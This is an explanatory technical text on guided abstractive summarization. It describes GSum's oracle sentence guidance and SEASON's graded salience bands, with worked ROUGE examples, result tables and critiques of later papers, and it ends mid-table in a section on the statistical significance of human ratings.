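Dou and colleagues choose the oracle sentences with a greedy algorithm, which picks one sentence at a time and never reconsiders a choice. Its inputs are the article, the reference and the number of sentences to pick, N:

1. Start with an empty selection.
2. For each remaining sentence, compute ROUGE-1 plus ROUGE-2 for the selection with that sentence added.
3. Add the sentence that gives the highest total.
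4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection contains N sentences.

For an article of 30 sentences and N = 3, this takes 87 ROUGE calculations, whereas checking every possible set of three would take 4,060.

Suppose a four-sentence article about the Harwick bridge has the reference summary "Harwick closes its bridge for 14 months". The table gives each sentence and the total it would produce in each round. ROUGE here is the F1 score, 2 × shared / (length of selection + length of reference), counted in words for ROUGE-1 and in word pairs for ROUGE-2.

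| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harwick closes bridge Monday | **0.77** | | |
| 2. Harwick closes Mill Street bridge | 0.70 | 0.53 | **0.71** |
| 3. Repairs will last 14 months | 0.53 | **0.93** | |
| 4. Shop owners oppose the closure | 0 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Sentence 1 has four words and the reference has seven. They share "Harwick", "closes" and "bridge", so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 7) = 0.55. They also share one word pair, "Harwick closes", so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 6) = 0.22. The total of 0.77 is the highest, so the algorithm selects sentence 1.

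In round 2, sentence 2 adds nothing because it only repeats words already in the selection, so it does no better than sentence 4, which shares no words with the reference. Sentence 3 adds "14 months" and is selected, even though it scored lower than sentence 2 on its own.

If N is 3, the algorithm runs a third round, although adding either remaining sentence would lower the total from 0.93 to 0.71. As printed in the paper, it resets its best score to zero at the start of each round, so it adds a sentence anyway. The two sentences tie, and it picks sentence 2, which comes earlier in the article. A version that kept the best score from the previous round would stop at two sentences. Oracle guidance can therefore include sentences that don't improve the match with the reference, and the model has to learn during training to ignore some of the guidance.

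### Why training needs oracle guidance

Training the model on predicted guidance seems sensible, because it always receives predicted guidance in real use and would learn how reliable the predictions are. Dou and colleagues tested this on CNN/Daily Mail. They trained the BertAbs version on each kind of guidance and evaluated each model with both kinds. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores. Unguided BertAbs scored 41.58.

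| Signal | Oracle training, predicted guidance at test | Oracle training, oracle guidance at test | Predicted training, predicted guidance at test | Predicted training, oracle guidance at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentences | 43.78 | 55.18 | 41.61 | 43.07 |
| Keywords | 42.21 | 45.08 | 41.72 | 41.76 |
| Relations | 41.40 | 45.96 | 40.29 | 40.67 |
| Retrieved summaries | 40.88 | 43.69 | 40.86 | 41.45 |

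With highlighted sentences as guidance, oracle training gave a gain of 2.2 points over the unguided model, while training on predicted sentences gave almost none. The proposed explanation is that predicted guidance often has little to do with the reference. Training rewards the model for predicting the reference's words, so if the guidance doesn't help with that, the model learns to ignore it and ends up as an unguided summarizer.

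Tests with oracle guidance support this explanation. The model trained on oracle sentences scored 11.4 points higher with oracle sentences at test time than with predicted ones. The model trained on predicted sentences gained only 1.5 points from the same change, so it had hardly learned to use its guidance.

Dou and colleagues conclude that training on oracle guidance is better for the other signals too. This holds for keywords and relations, but not clearly for retrieved summaries. For those, training on oracle guidance and training on predicted guidance differ by only 0.02 points on ROUGE-1, and the model trained on predicted guidance is slightly ahead on ROUGE-2 (18.5 versus 18.24).

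### What poor prediction costs

The unguided model scored 41.58. The guided model scored 43.78 with predicted sentences and 55.18 with oracle sentences, so predicted sentences gave about 16% of the gain from oracle sentences.

The guided model scores about the same as its guidance does when used directly as a summary. BertExt's sentences scored 43.25 alone, and the model guided by them scored 43.78. The oracle sentences scored 55.76 alone, slightly more than the model they guided. Most of the 11.4-point gap between BertExt guidance and oracle guidance therefore comes from choosing the wrong sentences rather than from writing them up badly.

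No predictor can be expected to close this gap completely and reach the upper bound of 55.18. The oracle chooses sentences by comparing them with the reference, and ROUGE scores the summary against the same reference. Another journalist might have picked different, equally important facts, and no system could know from the article alone which ones the reference would include.

Still, the gap shows how guidance can reduce informativeness. A model trained with oracle guidance learns that the guidance usually contains what the summary needs. If the predictor misses the sentence about the cost of a bridge repair, the model will probably leave out the cost, even though the whole article is still in its input. An unguided model might have included it.

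Dou and colleagues measured how strongly wrong guidance pulls a summary away from the right content. They split each reference summary in the test set into two halves and made oracle guidance for each half. They then gave the model guidance for one half and scored its summary against both halves. Scores against the first half were as follows:

| Signal | Guidance for the first half | Guidance for the second half | Loss |
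|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentences | 49.49 | 28.66 | 20.83 |
| Keywords | 40.52 | 33.35 | 7.17 |
| Relations | 40.45 | 33.56 | 6.89 |
| Retrieved summaries | 39.32 | 33.89 | 5.43 |

Highlighted sentences control the content of the summary about three times as strongly as the other signals, so they can help or harm it the most, depending on whether they are the right sentences. A user who wants a summary about one aspect of a story can highlight the relevant sentences. In an automatic system, an extractive summarizer selects the sentences, and the summary is unlikely to include a key fact that the extractive summarizer missed.

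The experiment is harsher than normal use, since a predictor rarely picks only sentences from the wrong half of the story. The researchers also randomly sampled guidance of varying quality and found that its quality correlated strongly with that of the summary.

### Results by signal and dataset

With predicted guidance, only highlighted sentences and keywords improved on the unguided model's ROUGE-1. Relations scored 0.2 points below it and retrieved summaries 0.7 points below. Dou and colleagues suggest that these two signals are hard to predict, which fits the table above, where both gave clear gains with oracle guidance.

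Sentence guidance scored highest overall, but not on every article. The researchers summarized each article with all four models and kept the summary with the highest ROUGE score against the reference. The sentence-guided model produced the best-scoring summary for 39% of articles, and each of the others did so for about 20%. The chosen summaries averaged 48.30 on ROUGE-1, compared with 43.78 for sentence guidance alone. The researchers conclude that the signals complement each other. They may, but choosing the best of four summaries this way would raise the score even if the models differed only by chance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the signals contribute.

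They then gave BART sentences chosen by MatchSum as guidance. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.66 to 45.94, ROUGE-2 from 21.53 to 22.32 and ROUGE-L from 41.35 to 42.48. MatchSum's sentences alone scored 44.41 on ROUGE-1, so the combination beat both of its parts on that metric. The documentation page *Dou et al. (2021)* in Repro, a package that reruns published models, reports scores close to these for the released system, at 45.80, 22.18 and 42.44.

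The advantage of sentences over keywords may depend on the underlying model. CTRLsum, a BART-based system that uses predicted keywords, scored 45.65 on ROUGE-1 for the same dataset, according to *Sequence Level Contrastive Learning for Text Summarization* (2021). That is 0.3 points behind the sentence-guided GSum, while keywords were 1.6 points behind sentences in the BertAbs experiments. CTRLsum also extracts its keywords differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance signal.

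On XSum, guidance made almost no difference. *Sequence Level Contrastive Learning for Text Summarization* lists these scores:

| System on XSum | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchSum's sentences alone | 24.86 | 4.66 | 18.41 |
| BART | 45.14 | 22.27 | 37.25 |
| GSum (BART guided by MatchSum) | 45.40 | 21.89 | 36.67 |

On XSum, GSum was 0.26 points ahead of BART on ROUGE-1 and behind it on the other two measures. Predicting the guidance sentences more accurately would probably not have helped much. Even oracle sentences, used directly as summaries, scored only 29.79 on ROUGE-1, about 15 points less than unguided BART. On CNN/Daily Mail, they scored 55.76, about 11 points more than BART. XSum references use many words that aren't in the article, so highlighting article sentences gives the model little information about the reference's wording.

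Dou and colleagues found the same pattern on four other datasets, three of which are not news. Guidance helped most where the references stay close to the source text. On PubMed, a collection of scientific papers, it raised ROUGE-1 from 36.04 to 37.82 with BertAbs and from 44.72 to 45.09 with BART. It also improved results on *New York Times* articles, but not on Reddit posts, where the summaries are highly abstractive and BART was already strong.

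These scores can't show whether guidance makes summaries more faithful on XSum. As the Goldsmith example showed, a summary can lose ROUGE points by leaving out an unsupported detail that the reference contains. Guidance that kept a model from adding such details might therefore improve faithfulness while ROUGE stayed the same or fell.

Guidance also helped less when models were trained on one news dataset and tested on another. The sentence-guided model did better than unguided abstractive models but no better than an extractive summarizer. The researchers suspect that the model relied too little on its guidance, and suggest sometimes withholding the article during training so that the model has to use the guidance.

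### Human ratings of faithfulness

Dou and colleagues randomly sampled 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set and asked three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate the summaries of each from 1 to 3, where 3 meant perfectly faithful to the article. All the models compared were versions of BertAbs.

| Model | Average faithfulness rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided BertAbs | 2.117 | 41.58 |
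| Guided by highlighted sentences | 2.393 | 43.78 |
| Guided by keywords | 2.347 | 42.21 |
| Guided by relations | 2.303 | 41.40 |
| Guided by retrieved summaries | 2.310 | 40.88 |

Raters scored all four guided models significantly higher than the unguided one (p < 0.001). Each model received 300 ratings, so the gain of 0.276 for highlighted sentences is equivalent to 83 ratings moving up by one step. A score of 2.393 is still well short of perfect faithfulness.

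Relations and retrieved summaries raised the faithfulness rating but lowered ROUGE by less than one point. Informativeness may have fallen as faithfulness rose, but the raters did not judge informativeness, and a drop this small could also come from different wording.

The study also had no control model with useless guidance, such as randomly picked sentences, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attention step and parameters. Its ratings apply only to BertAbs, a weaker summarizer than BART. In Wang and colleagues' yes/no evaluation, GSum built on BART scored within three points of unguided BART on faithfulness, so guidance may have less to correct in a stronger base model.

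The researchers also tried to measure faithfulness automatically with FactCC, a model trained to check whether a summary is consistent with its article. Only about 10% of the human-written references passed. Since references on CNN/Daily Mail are mostly faithful, the researchers concluded that FactCC was not a good indicator of errors in this experiment.

### New words and an imported hallucination

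A guided model could raise its faithfulness by repeating its guidance. To check for this, Dou and colleagues counted novel n-grams, which are words or short word sequences that appear in the summary but not in the article. All four guided models produced more of them than unguided BertAbs. They also produced more novel n-grams that occur in the reference, so at least some of the new wording matched what a journalist had written. Their explanation is that training teaches the model to compress and paraphrase its guidance, because the reference is usually a shorter version of the oracle sentences.

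The finding may not carry over to BART, which copies far more. *Sequence Level Contrastive Learning for Text Summarization* reports that 1.6% of the words in BART's summaries on the CNN/Daily Mail validation set were absent from the article, compared with 13.6% in the reference summaries.

Novel phrases can also be made up. For the story about Nathan Dailo, one sample summary used guidance retrieved from the training data about a different person, Karen Wiltshire, an award-winning photographer and mother of two from Poole who sends newborn babies to sleep before photographing them. Both stories involve sending babies to sleep. The model's summary began with a "mother-of-two from sydney" who had won an award for photographing children, then described Dailo and his video correctly.

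The article step corrected one detail of the retrieved summary, replacing Poole with Sydney, which is in the article, but it kept the mother and the award, which are not. The opening sentence is an extrinsic hallucination that the guidance introduced. An unguided model would have been very unlikely to write it, since nothing in the article suggests a prize or a photographer.

Details from a retrieved summary don't always end up in the model's output. For the same article, another retrieved summary described a father who had posted a video of his son's tooth being pulled out by a golf ball. The model's summary correctly stated that Dailo had posted a video to his YouTube channel and didn't mention a tooth or a golf ball, so the guidance supplied only a way of telling the story.

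Garbled guidance can also be harmless. One set of relations for this article included the meaningless triple (has drifted, has received, 26,000 views), but the summary correctly stated that the clip had received 26,000 views. Guidance sentences, keywords and relations refer to the article's own content, so a reader of the article can at least check them, whereas a retrieved summary can be accurate about the story it was written for but wrong about this one.

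The human ratings give a broader picture than these few selected examples. Summaries with retrieved guidance averaged 2.310, compared with 2.117 for the unguided model, so imported errors of this kind were probably not common enough to cancel the benefit.

### Keyword guidance before GSum

Researchers had used keywords to guide summarizers before GSum. *Keywords-Guided Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that people tend to include a sentence's keywords when they summarize it. Its model learns to extract the keywords and write the summary at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate program to predict the guidance. The keywords help the encoder filter information from the input sentence, and the decoder can draw on and copy from both the sentence and the keywords. The model outperformed competing models on Gigaword, where the input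 is a single sentence.

In GSum, the keywords reach only the decoder. This makes it simpler to swap one signal for another, but each new signal still requires retraining. Hardy (2021), in *Guiding Abstractive Summarization using Structural Information*, criticizes both models for this retraining and proposes leaving the summarizer unchanged. A separate model picks out key phrases, and the summarizer must include them when it searches for the best word sequence.

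This approach had mixed results. In one example, the key phrases supplied information that the unguided summary had missed. In another, the summary would have contained the required phrases anyway, and forcing them in caused a hallucination. GSum's softer method has the opposite weakness, since the model can leave out what the guidance contains.

GSum also needs a second summarizer to produce its highlighted sentences in real use. *Domain-specific Guided Summarization for Mental Health Posts* (2024) describes this as a limitation and instead uses specialized terms as guidance, extracted the same way in training and testing. This suits a field with its own vocabulary, but general news has no such fixed list of terms, so a news system still has to predict what matters in each article.

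### Discourse units after GSum

A sentence can contain one key fact and several minor ones, and highlighting the whole sentence emphasizes them all equally. Dou and colleagues suggested using elementary discourse units as a guidance signal in future work. These are segments of text, often single clauses, that each express one idea, so a system can highlight a clause about a bridge closure without highlighting one about the weather that day.

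The system in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Text Summarization with EDUs Using BART* (Delpisheh, 2023) gives discourse units to the BART version of GSum as guidance, using an existing extractive model to identify the important ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, its ROUGE-1 was 0.54 (54 on the scale used above), compared with 0.45 for highlighted sentences and 0.44 for unguided BART.

The gain is surprisingly large. The score is almost as high as the 55.18 that GSum reached with oracle sentences, and about 8 points higher than any of the predicted-guidance results above. The thesis describes selecting the units labelled 1, meaning important. If those labels came from the reference summaries, the test used oracle guidance and the comparison with predicted sentences is unfair. The score is best read as an upper bound until someone repeats the test with units predicted from the article alone.

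The faithfulness measures, all automatic, gave a less clear result:

| Guidance for BART | Entailment | Question answering | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.049 | 0.578 |
| Highlighted sentences | 0.925 | 0.067 | 0.850 |
| Discourse units | 0.916 | 0.084 | 0.738 |
| Both | 0.929 | 0.093 | 0.854 |

The entailment score estimates whether the summary follows from the article. The question-answering score measures whether the article and the summary give the same answers to questions about the summary, and the similarity score compares sentences in the summary with those in the article. Discourse units alone did better than sentences on question answering but worse on the other two measures, and they did not beat unguided BART on entailment. Using both signals gave the highest score on all three measures, but only slightly beat sentences alone on entailment and similarity.

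In *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking* (2023), one BART model generates several different plans for an article, each a list of discourse units copied from the text. A second model writes one summary for each plan, and a third program ranks the summaries and selects the best. This makes the system less dependent on any single plan, because one plan may include a key fact that another misses. Compared with earlier published methods, it raised ROUGE-2 by 0.88 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 2.01 on *New York Times* articles, but only 0.38 on XSum.

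## Guidance as graded sentence importance

Discourse units make the highlighted pieces smaller, but a system still has to highlight each piece or leave it out. Wang and colleagues object to this choice, so their model, SEASON, grades every sentence by its salience, meaning how much it contributes to the article's main content. The decoder reads the whole article with these grades attached.

### The objection to a fixed number of sentences

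GSum highlights the same number of sentences for every article in a dataset. Dou and colleagues used three for CNN/Daily Mail, two for XSum and four for *New York Times* articles. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed number can be too low or too high. Three highlights miss half of the sentences that belong in the summary when there are six. If there is only one, the other two highlights are noise, which is a problem because the model has learned in training to rely on its highlights.

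*Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a fixed number directly. It used the BertAbs version of GSum to condense a radiologist's findings on a chest X-ray into a short conclusion. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on two collections of reports.

| Guidance | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 62.0 |
| One extracted sentence for every report | 46.3 | 60.1 |
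| All sentences above a probability threshold | 49.9 | 62.2 |
| Oracle sentences | 58.8 | 68.8 |

Guidance with one sentence per report was worse than no guidance. The oracle chose more than one sentence for 46% of the MIMIC-CXR reports, so a single sentence was often too little. Letting the number of sentences vary made guidance useful on MIMIC-CXR, but guidance only matched the unguided model on OpenI, where the conclusions reuse less of the findings' wording.

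Senior medical students then compared 100 MIMIC-CXR summaries from each system with the radiologists' own conclusions. The unguided model left out 70 findings and added 51, while the model guided by a varying number of sentences left out 58 and added 72. An added finding can still be true to the report, but an automatic check suggested that 29% of the guided model's additions contradicted it, compared with 23% of the unguided model's. Guidance therefore seems to have improved informativeness but somewhat reduced faithfulness.

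The experiment supports the objection to using a fixed number of sentences, but also shows that a system can vary the number and still treat each sentence as either selected or not selected. SEASON goes further by grading sentences by importance instead.

### How SEASON assigns sentences to bands

For training, each sentence needs a correct grade. Wang and colleagues compute the ROUGE-L score between every article sentence and the reference summary, then divide the sentences by score into top, middle and bottom bands of 15%, 35% and 50%. The percentages apply to all sentences in the dataset, so one article may have six sentences in the top band and another none.

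SEASON scores each sentence independently, whereas GSum's greedy selection depends on the sentences already chosen. In the four-sentence Harwick article from earlier, "Harwick closes bridge Monday" has a ROUGE-L of 0.55 against the reference, "Harwick closes Mill Street bridge" has 0.50 and "Repairs will last 14 months" has 0.33. The greedy algorithm picked the repairs sentence second because the other bridge sentence added nothing new. SEASON ranks that bridge sentence above the repairs sentence, so its decoder has to avoid the repetition.

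When it summarizes a new article, SEASON has to predict the bands:

1. It inserts a special token before each sentence, and the encoder reads the whole article. The encoder's output for the token before sentence j is a vector hⱼ that represents the sentence.
2. A one-layer classifier turns hⱼ into a probability for each band.
3. Each band has its own embedding, a vector learned in training. The model averages the three embeddings, weighted by the probabilities.
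4. It adds the average to the keys of every word in the sentence, and the decoder writes the summary.

For band l, the classifier's probability is:

P(zⱼ = l | x) = exp((wₗ · hⱼ + bₗ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((wₘ · hⱼ + bₘ) / τ)

Here zⱼ is the band of sentence j, and w and b are learned. The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the likeliest band. The average, or expected, embedding is:

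fⱼ = Σₗ P(zⱼ = l | x) Emb(l)

The cross-attention step is the same as in an ordinary decoder except for the keys. If eᵢ is the encoded article word i, and word i belongs to sentence j, then:

score of word i = Qy · K(eᵢ + fⱼ) / √d = Qy · Keᵢ / √d + Qy · Kfⱼ / √d

The first term is the ordinary score. The second raises or lowers the scores of all words in the sentence by the same amount, which depends on y, the decoder's state at that point in the summary. The output is still the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢVeᵢ. Because the values Veᵢ do not include fⱼ, the band affects how much the decoder attends to a sentence but not the content it receives from that sentence.

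Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, use the same property to make large language models attend more to highlighted parts of a prompt. They edit the keys because each key belongs to one input word and controls how much attention that word receives. They also show that their edit is mathematically equivalent to adding a term to the attention scores.

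SEASON learns both tasks at once by minimizing the sum of two losses. For an article with N sentences and a reference of T words:

L_cls = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P(zⱼ | x)

L_lm = −(1/T) Σₖ log p(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x, f)

L_total = L_lm + α L_cls

The first loss penalizes wrong bands, and the second penalizes giving reference words low probability. Wang and colleagues set α to 1.5, although values of 0.5 and 1.0 changed ROUGE-1 by at most 0.02. During training, the decoder receives the embedding of the correct band, for the same reason that GSum trains on oracle guidance.

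The classifier's training targets also give some weight to neighboring bands. For a top-band sentence, the target is 0.8 for the top band and 0.2 for the middle, so the loss is larger when the classifier places the sentence in the bottom band than in the middle one. Because the classifier shares the summarizer's encoder, SEASON doesn't need a separate extractive summarizer like the one GSum uses.

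### Hard and soft choice for one sentence

Wang and colleagues compare the expected embedding, which they call soft, with a simpler "hard" rule that takes the embedding of the most likely band.

Take the sentence "Shop owners oppose the closure". Suppose the classifier gives it a probability of 0.45 for the top band, 0.40 for the middle and 0.15 for the bottom. Real embeddings are long vectors, but suppose these have two numbers each: (2, 0) for the top band, (0, 1) for the middle and (−2, 0) for the bottom. With τ = 1, the soft embedding is:

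0.45 × (2, 0) + 0.40 × (0, 1) + 0.15 × (−2, 0) = (0.6, 0.4)

The hard embedding is (2, 0), as if the classifier had been certain. Suppose also that the decoder's query at this step, after projection and scaling, is (0.5, 0). The hard embedding then adds 1.0 to the score of each word in the sentence, which multiplies the word's weight by 2.7 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The soft embedding adds 0.3, which multiplies the weight by 1.35.

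A slight change in the article's wording might swap the first two probabilities. The table shows the effect on the embedding and, in brackets, on the multiplier.

| Top, middle, bottom | Hard | Soft, τ = 1 | Soft, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | (2, 0) [2.72] | (0.60, 0.40) [1.35] | (0.94, 0.42) [1.60] |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | (0, 1) [1.00] | (0.50, 0.45) [1.28] | (0.71, 0.53) [1.43] |

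A shift of five percentage points removes the whole boost under the hard rule but barely changes it under the soft rule. Setting τ to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06 in the first row. These values fall between those of the hard and soft rules.

On the CNN/Daily Mail validation articles, hard choice scored 46.48 on ROUGE-1, soft choice with τ = 1 scored 46.59, and soft choice with τ = 0.5 scored 46.98. Plain averaging added little, and most of the improvement came from sharpening the probabilities before averaging. This may be because the decoder is trained only on pure band embeddings, and sharpening brings the blends closer to them.

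### What the decoder can still do

A summarizer that receives only the extracted sentences cannot use the rest of the article. SEASON alters the keys of a bottom-band sentence but leaves its content intact, so the decoder can still use a name, date or fact from it that the classifier scored too low.

Because the added term depends on the decoder's state, the decoder can also weight the bands differently at different points. For example, it can learn to rely on them when starting a new sentence and mostly ignore them when generating the surname of someone it has just mentioned. Wang and colleagues contrast this with adding a salience score directly to the attention scores, which gives the model less flexibility to learn how much of the signal to use.

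The objection that hard selection loses information applies only partly to GSum, because its decoder can also read the entire article. However, its guidance does not distinguish a sentence that narrowly missed selection from an irrelevant one, since it omits both.

### How many bands

Wang and colleagues chose the bands by a greedy search. They found the best cut-off for two bands, kept it, and then looked for the best additional cut-off. The scores below are for the CNN/Daily Mail validation articles. The information column is calculated here from the band sizes and gives the average number of bits that a correct label conveys about a sentence.

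| Bands | Share of sentences, most to least salient | Information per label | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15%, 85% | 0.61 bits | 45.94 |
| 3 | 15%, 35%, 50% | 1.44 bits | 46.38 |
| 4 | 15%, 35%, 20%, 30% | 1.93 bits | 46.37 |

With two bands, the label does not distinguish among the lower 85% of sentences. A third band separates background that may be worth mentioning from sentences that rarely are. A fourth adds more information if it is correct, but the classifier has to distinguish sentences whose ROUGE scores differ only slightly, and its mistakes give the decoder wrong guidance. The extra errors roughly offset the extra information.

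The best split was the same on Newsroom. The search measured which cut-offs help one summarizer match reference summaries, not how journalists distribute information, and three and four bands differ by only 0.01 on ROUGE-1. These results don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that 15 and 50 are natural proportions for news articles, which they say could be useful to journalists. They acknowledge that other languages may need different cut-offs.

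### ROUGE results and ablations

The full model scored higher than both BART and GSum on CNN/Daily Mail:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 44.21 | 21.23 | 41.17 |
| GSum | 45.94 | 22.32 | 42.48 |
| SEASON | 46.27 | 22.64 | 43.08 |

The lead over BART is solid at about two points. The lead over GSum is a third of a point on ROUGE-1, and Wang and colleagues took GSum's scores from the GSum paper. Other researchers reran GSum and got 45.80 and 45.69, so differences in software and setup alone can shift a score by up to a quarter of a point.

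On Newsroom, SEASON scored 46.00 on ROUGE-1, only half a point above BART's 45.50. PEGASUS scored slightly higher than SEASON on ROUGE-2 (33.51 versus 33.37). The paper's conclusion gives different gains for Newsroom, but those are SEASON's gains over GSum on CNN/Daily Mail.

To find out where the improvement came from, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model and tested each version on CNN/Daily Mail:

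| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.21 | 21.23 | 41.17 |
| Learns to predict bands, but the decoder doesn't receive them | 44.57 | 21.55 | 41.49 |
| Decoder receives predicted bands (full SEASON) | 46.27 | 22.64 | 43.08 |
| Decoder receives the correct bands | 54.85 | 31.36 | 52.14 |

Learning to predict the bands improved performance by 0.36 points even when the decoder never used the predictions, probably because the task trained the encoder to represent importance. Adding the bands to the keys contributed another 1.70 points, over four-fifths of the total gain.

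With correct bands, ROUGE-1 rose by a further 8.58 points to 54.85, which is an upper bound, like GSum's score with oracle sentences. Predicted bands achieved about 19% of the possible gain over BART, close to the 16% that predicted sentences achieved in GSum's BertAbs experiments. With graded importance, the main difficulty is still predicting what the reference will include.

### Articles with more and less abstractive summaries

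Wang and colleagues expected flexible guidance to help most when the reference departs from the article's wording. They divided the CNN/Daily Mail test set into three equal groups by density, a measure from Grusky and colleagues that is high when a summary reuses long stretches of the article. SEASON scored higher on ROUGE-2 than the other systems in all three groups, and its improvement was slightly larger in the abstractive and mixed groups than in the extractive one.

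This is the opposite of the pattern for GSum, which helped most on datasets whose references stay close to the article. But even the most abstractive third of CNN/Daily Mail is made up of bullet points that stay close to the article. Wang and colleagues didn't test SEASON on XSum, where sentence guidance had almost no effect, so it is unclear whether graded importance would help with truly abstractive summaries.

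### Later work on hard and soft selection

Later researchers have used both approaches. *Extract-and-Abstract* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites SEASON as one inspiration for changing the attention step, but returns to selecting text outright instead of grading it. Like SEASON, its model predicts importance with the summarizer's own encoder. It then sets the attention weights of all unselected text to zero, so the decoder can't read that text directly.

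They first compared highlighting methods using oracle guidance in a BERT-based summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail. A hard mask on everything but the oracle sentences gave a ROUGE-1 of 52.63, below the 55.18 of GSum, which also kept the rest of the article. Masking everything but the oracle discourse units, which are smaller than sentences, gave 57.27. The comparison did not include SEASON.

With predicted discourse units, their BART version scored 45.31, one point above their own BART and 0.4 below their rerun of GSum. On Reddit posts it gained 0.4 points on ROUGE-1 but lost 0.2 on ROUGE-2.

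An older experiment also favoured a hard mask. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, used a summarizer that can either copy a word from the article or generate one. A separate model estimated how likely each article word was to appear in the summary, and the summarizer could copy only words whose probability exceeded a threshold. This hard mask scored 41.22 on ROUGE-1, while a soft version that multiplied the copying weights by the estimated probabilities scored 38.45.

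The hard mask prevented the summarizer from copying whole sentences, a common fault of the unmasked version. But the mask restricted only copying, so the summarizer could still generate any word. The soft version was also trained differently, learning selection and summarization together, so the gap between the soft and hard versions doesn't isolate the effect of softness.

Other papers also kept graded importance. *Curriculum-Guided Abstractive Summarization* (2023) adds a cross-attention layer to BART that uses sentence importance, predicted by a classifier as a continuous score rather than a band. Sotudeh and Goharian (2024), in *Learning to Rank Salient Content for Query-focused Summarization*, use graded importance only as an extra training task, much like the SEASON version whose decoder doesn't receive the bands. Their model learns to rank segments of a long document while learning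 to summarize the document in answer to a question.

On meeting transcripts, the extra ranking task raised ROUGE-1 from 37.05 to 38.82, a much larger gain than SEASON's 0.36. On a scale of 1 to 5, annotators rated the summaries 4.36 for relevance and 3.88 for faithfulness, compared with 4.15 and 3.72 for the better of two competing systems. They didn't rate the same model without the ranking task, so it is unclear from the ratings how much of the difference came from that task.

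Large language models choose content without a salience classifier, but their choices may not match what readers want. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of decreasing length and recorded which questions about the source the summaries could still answer. Each model's priorities were almost identical from run to run (average rank correlation 0.98) but correlated at only 0.24 with experts' ratings of the same questions. The experts often disagreed with one another too, and the texts were research papers and meeting transcripts rather than news. The study recommends that users who care about particular content tell the model explicitly what priority to give it.

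Such signals often select some sentences and leave out the rest. A prompt in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) instructs the model to first pick the most salient sentences, up to 3 from a text of 6 sentences or fewer and up to 14 from a text of more than 60. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical notes, ranks sentences by the model's attention and keeps a fixed proportion for the later steps. Both select more sentences from longer texts, but a long article can still have only one important sentence.

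The closest recent counterpart to SEASON is *HAS* (Chu and Lao, 2026), which works on video. It gives every frame an importance score h between 0 and 1 and adds a multiple of log(h + ε) to the model's attention scores, where the small constant ε keeps any frame's weight from falling to zero. With a multiple of 1, a frame with a score of 0.2 keeps about a fifth of its original weight before rescaling. The method needs only a short tuning of how strongly to apply the scores, without retraining the language model.

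Chu and Lao compared weighting video frames with selecting some and discarding the rest, using recorded scientific talks. As they allowed more frames, the summaries from selected frames soon stopped including more facts from the talk, while those from the weighted video kept improving. Weighting averaged 50.1 across several models on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 40.1 and 42.1 for two of the models without it. Fully retraining one of those models on such talks raised its score to 71.9, so weighting achieved only part of the improvement possible with training.

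## A yes/no comparison of guided and unguided summaries

SEASON scores higher than BART and GSum on ROUGE, but this does not show whether people find its summaries better. Wang and colleagues tested this with the yes/no evaluation described earlier, in which annotators judged and ranked summaries by GSum, SEASON and unguided BART alongside the references.

### The votes and the rankings

The table gives the percentage of votes in each summary's favour, with the number of votes in brackets. A favourable vote on faithfulness means the annotator found no added information.

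| Summary | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.21% (259) | 76.77% (228) | 85.86% (255) |
| GSum | 78.45% (233) | 79.46% (236) | 26.94% (80) |
| SEASON | 88.89% (264) | 78.11% (232) | 87.88% (261) |
| Reference | 77.78% (231) | 75.76% (225) | 72.39% (215) |

The percentages are shares of 297 votes, three for each of 99 articles. The next table gives the rankings in votes, and the votes for each place also add up to 297.

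| Summary | Ranked 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 103 | 91 | 63 | 40 | 2.13 |
| GSum | 33 | 46 | 74 | 144 | 3.11 |
| SEASON | 104 | 88 | 72 | 33 | 2.11 |
| Reference | 57 | 72 | 88 | 80 | 2.64 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SEASON is the most informative and fluent system, that GSum is the most faithful, and that both guided systems are more faithful than BART. They also point out that SEASON has the best average rank and the most first places, though it leads in first places by one vote, 104 to 103.

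### Which gaps are larger than chance

Two equally good systems would still get slightly different numbers of votes by luck. A two-proportion z-test compares the gap between two shares with the gap that luck typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is their average and n is the number of votes per system. If the votes are independent and the true shares are equal, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

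GSum's share of faithful summaries is 236/297 = 0.7946 and BART's is 228/297 = 0.7677, with an average of 0.7811. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7811 × 0.2189 / 297) = 0.0339, so z = 0.0269 / 0.0339 = 0.79. Two equally faithful systems would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time.

| Comparison | Question | Gap in votes | Gap in percentage points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
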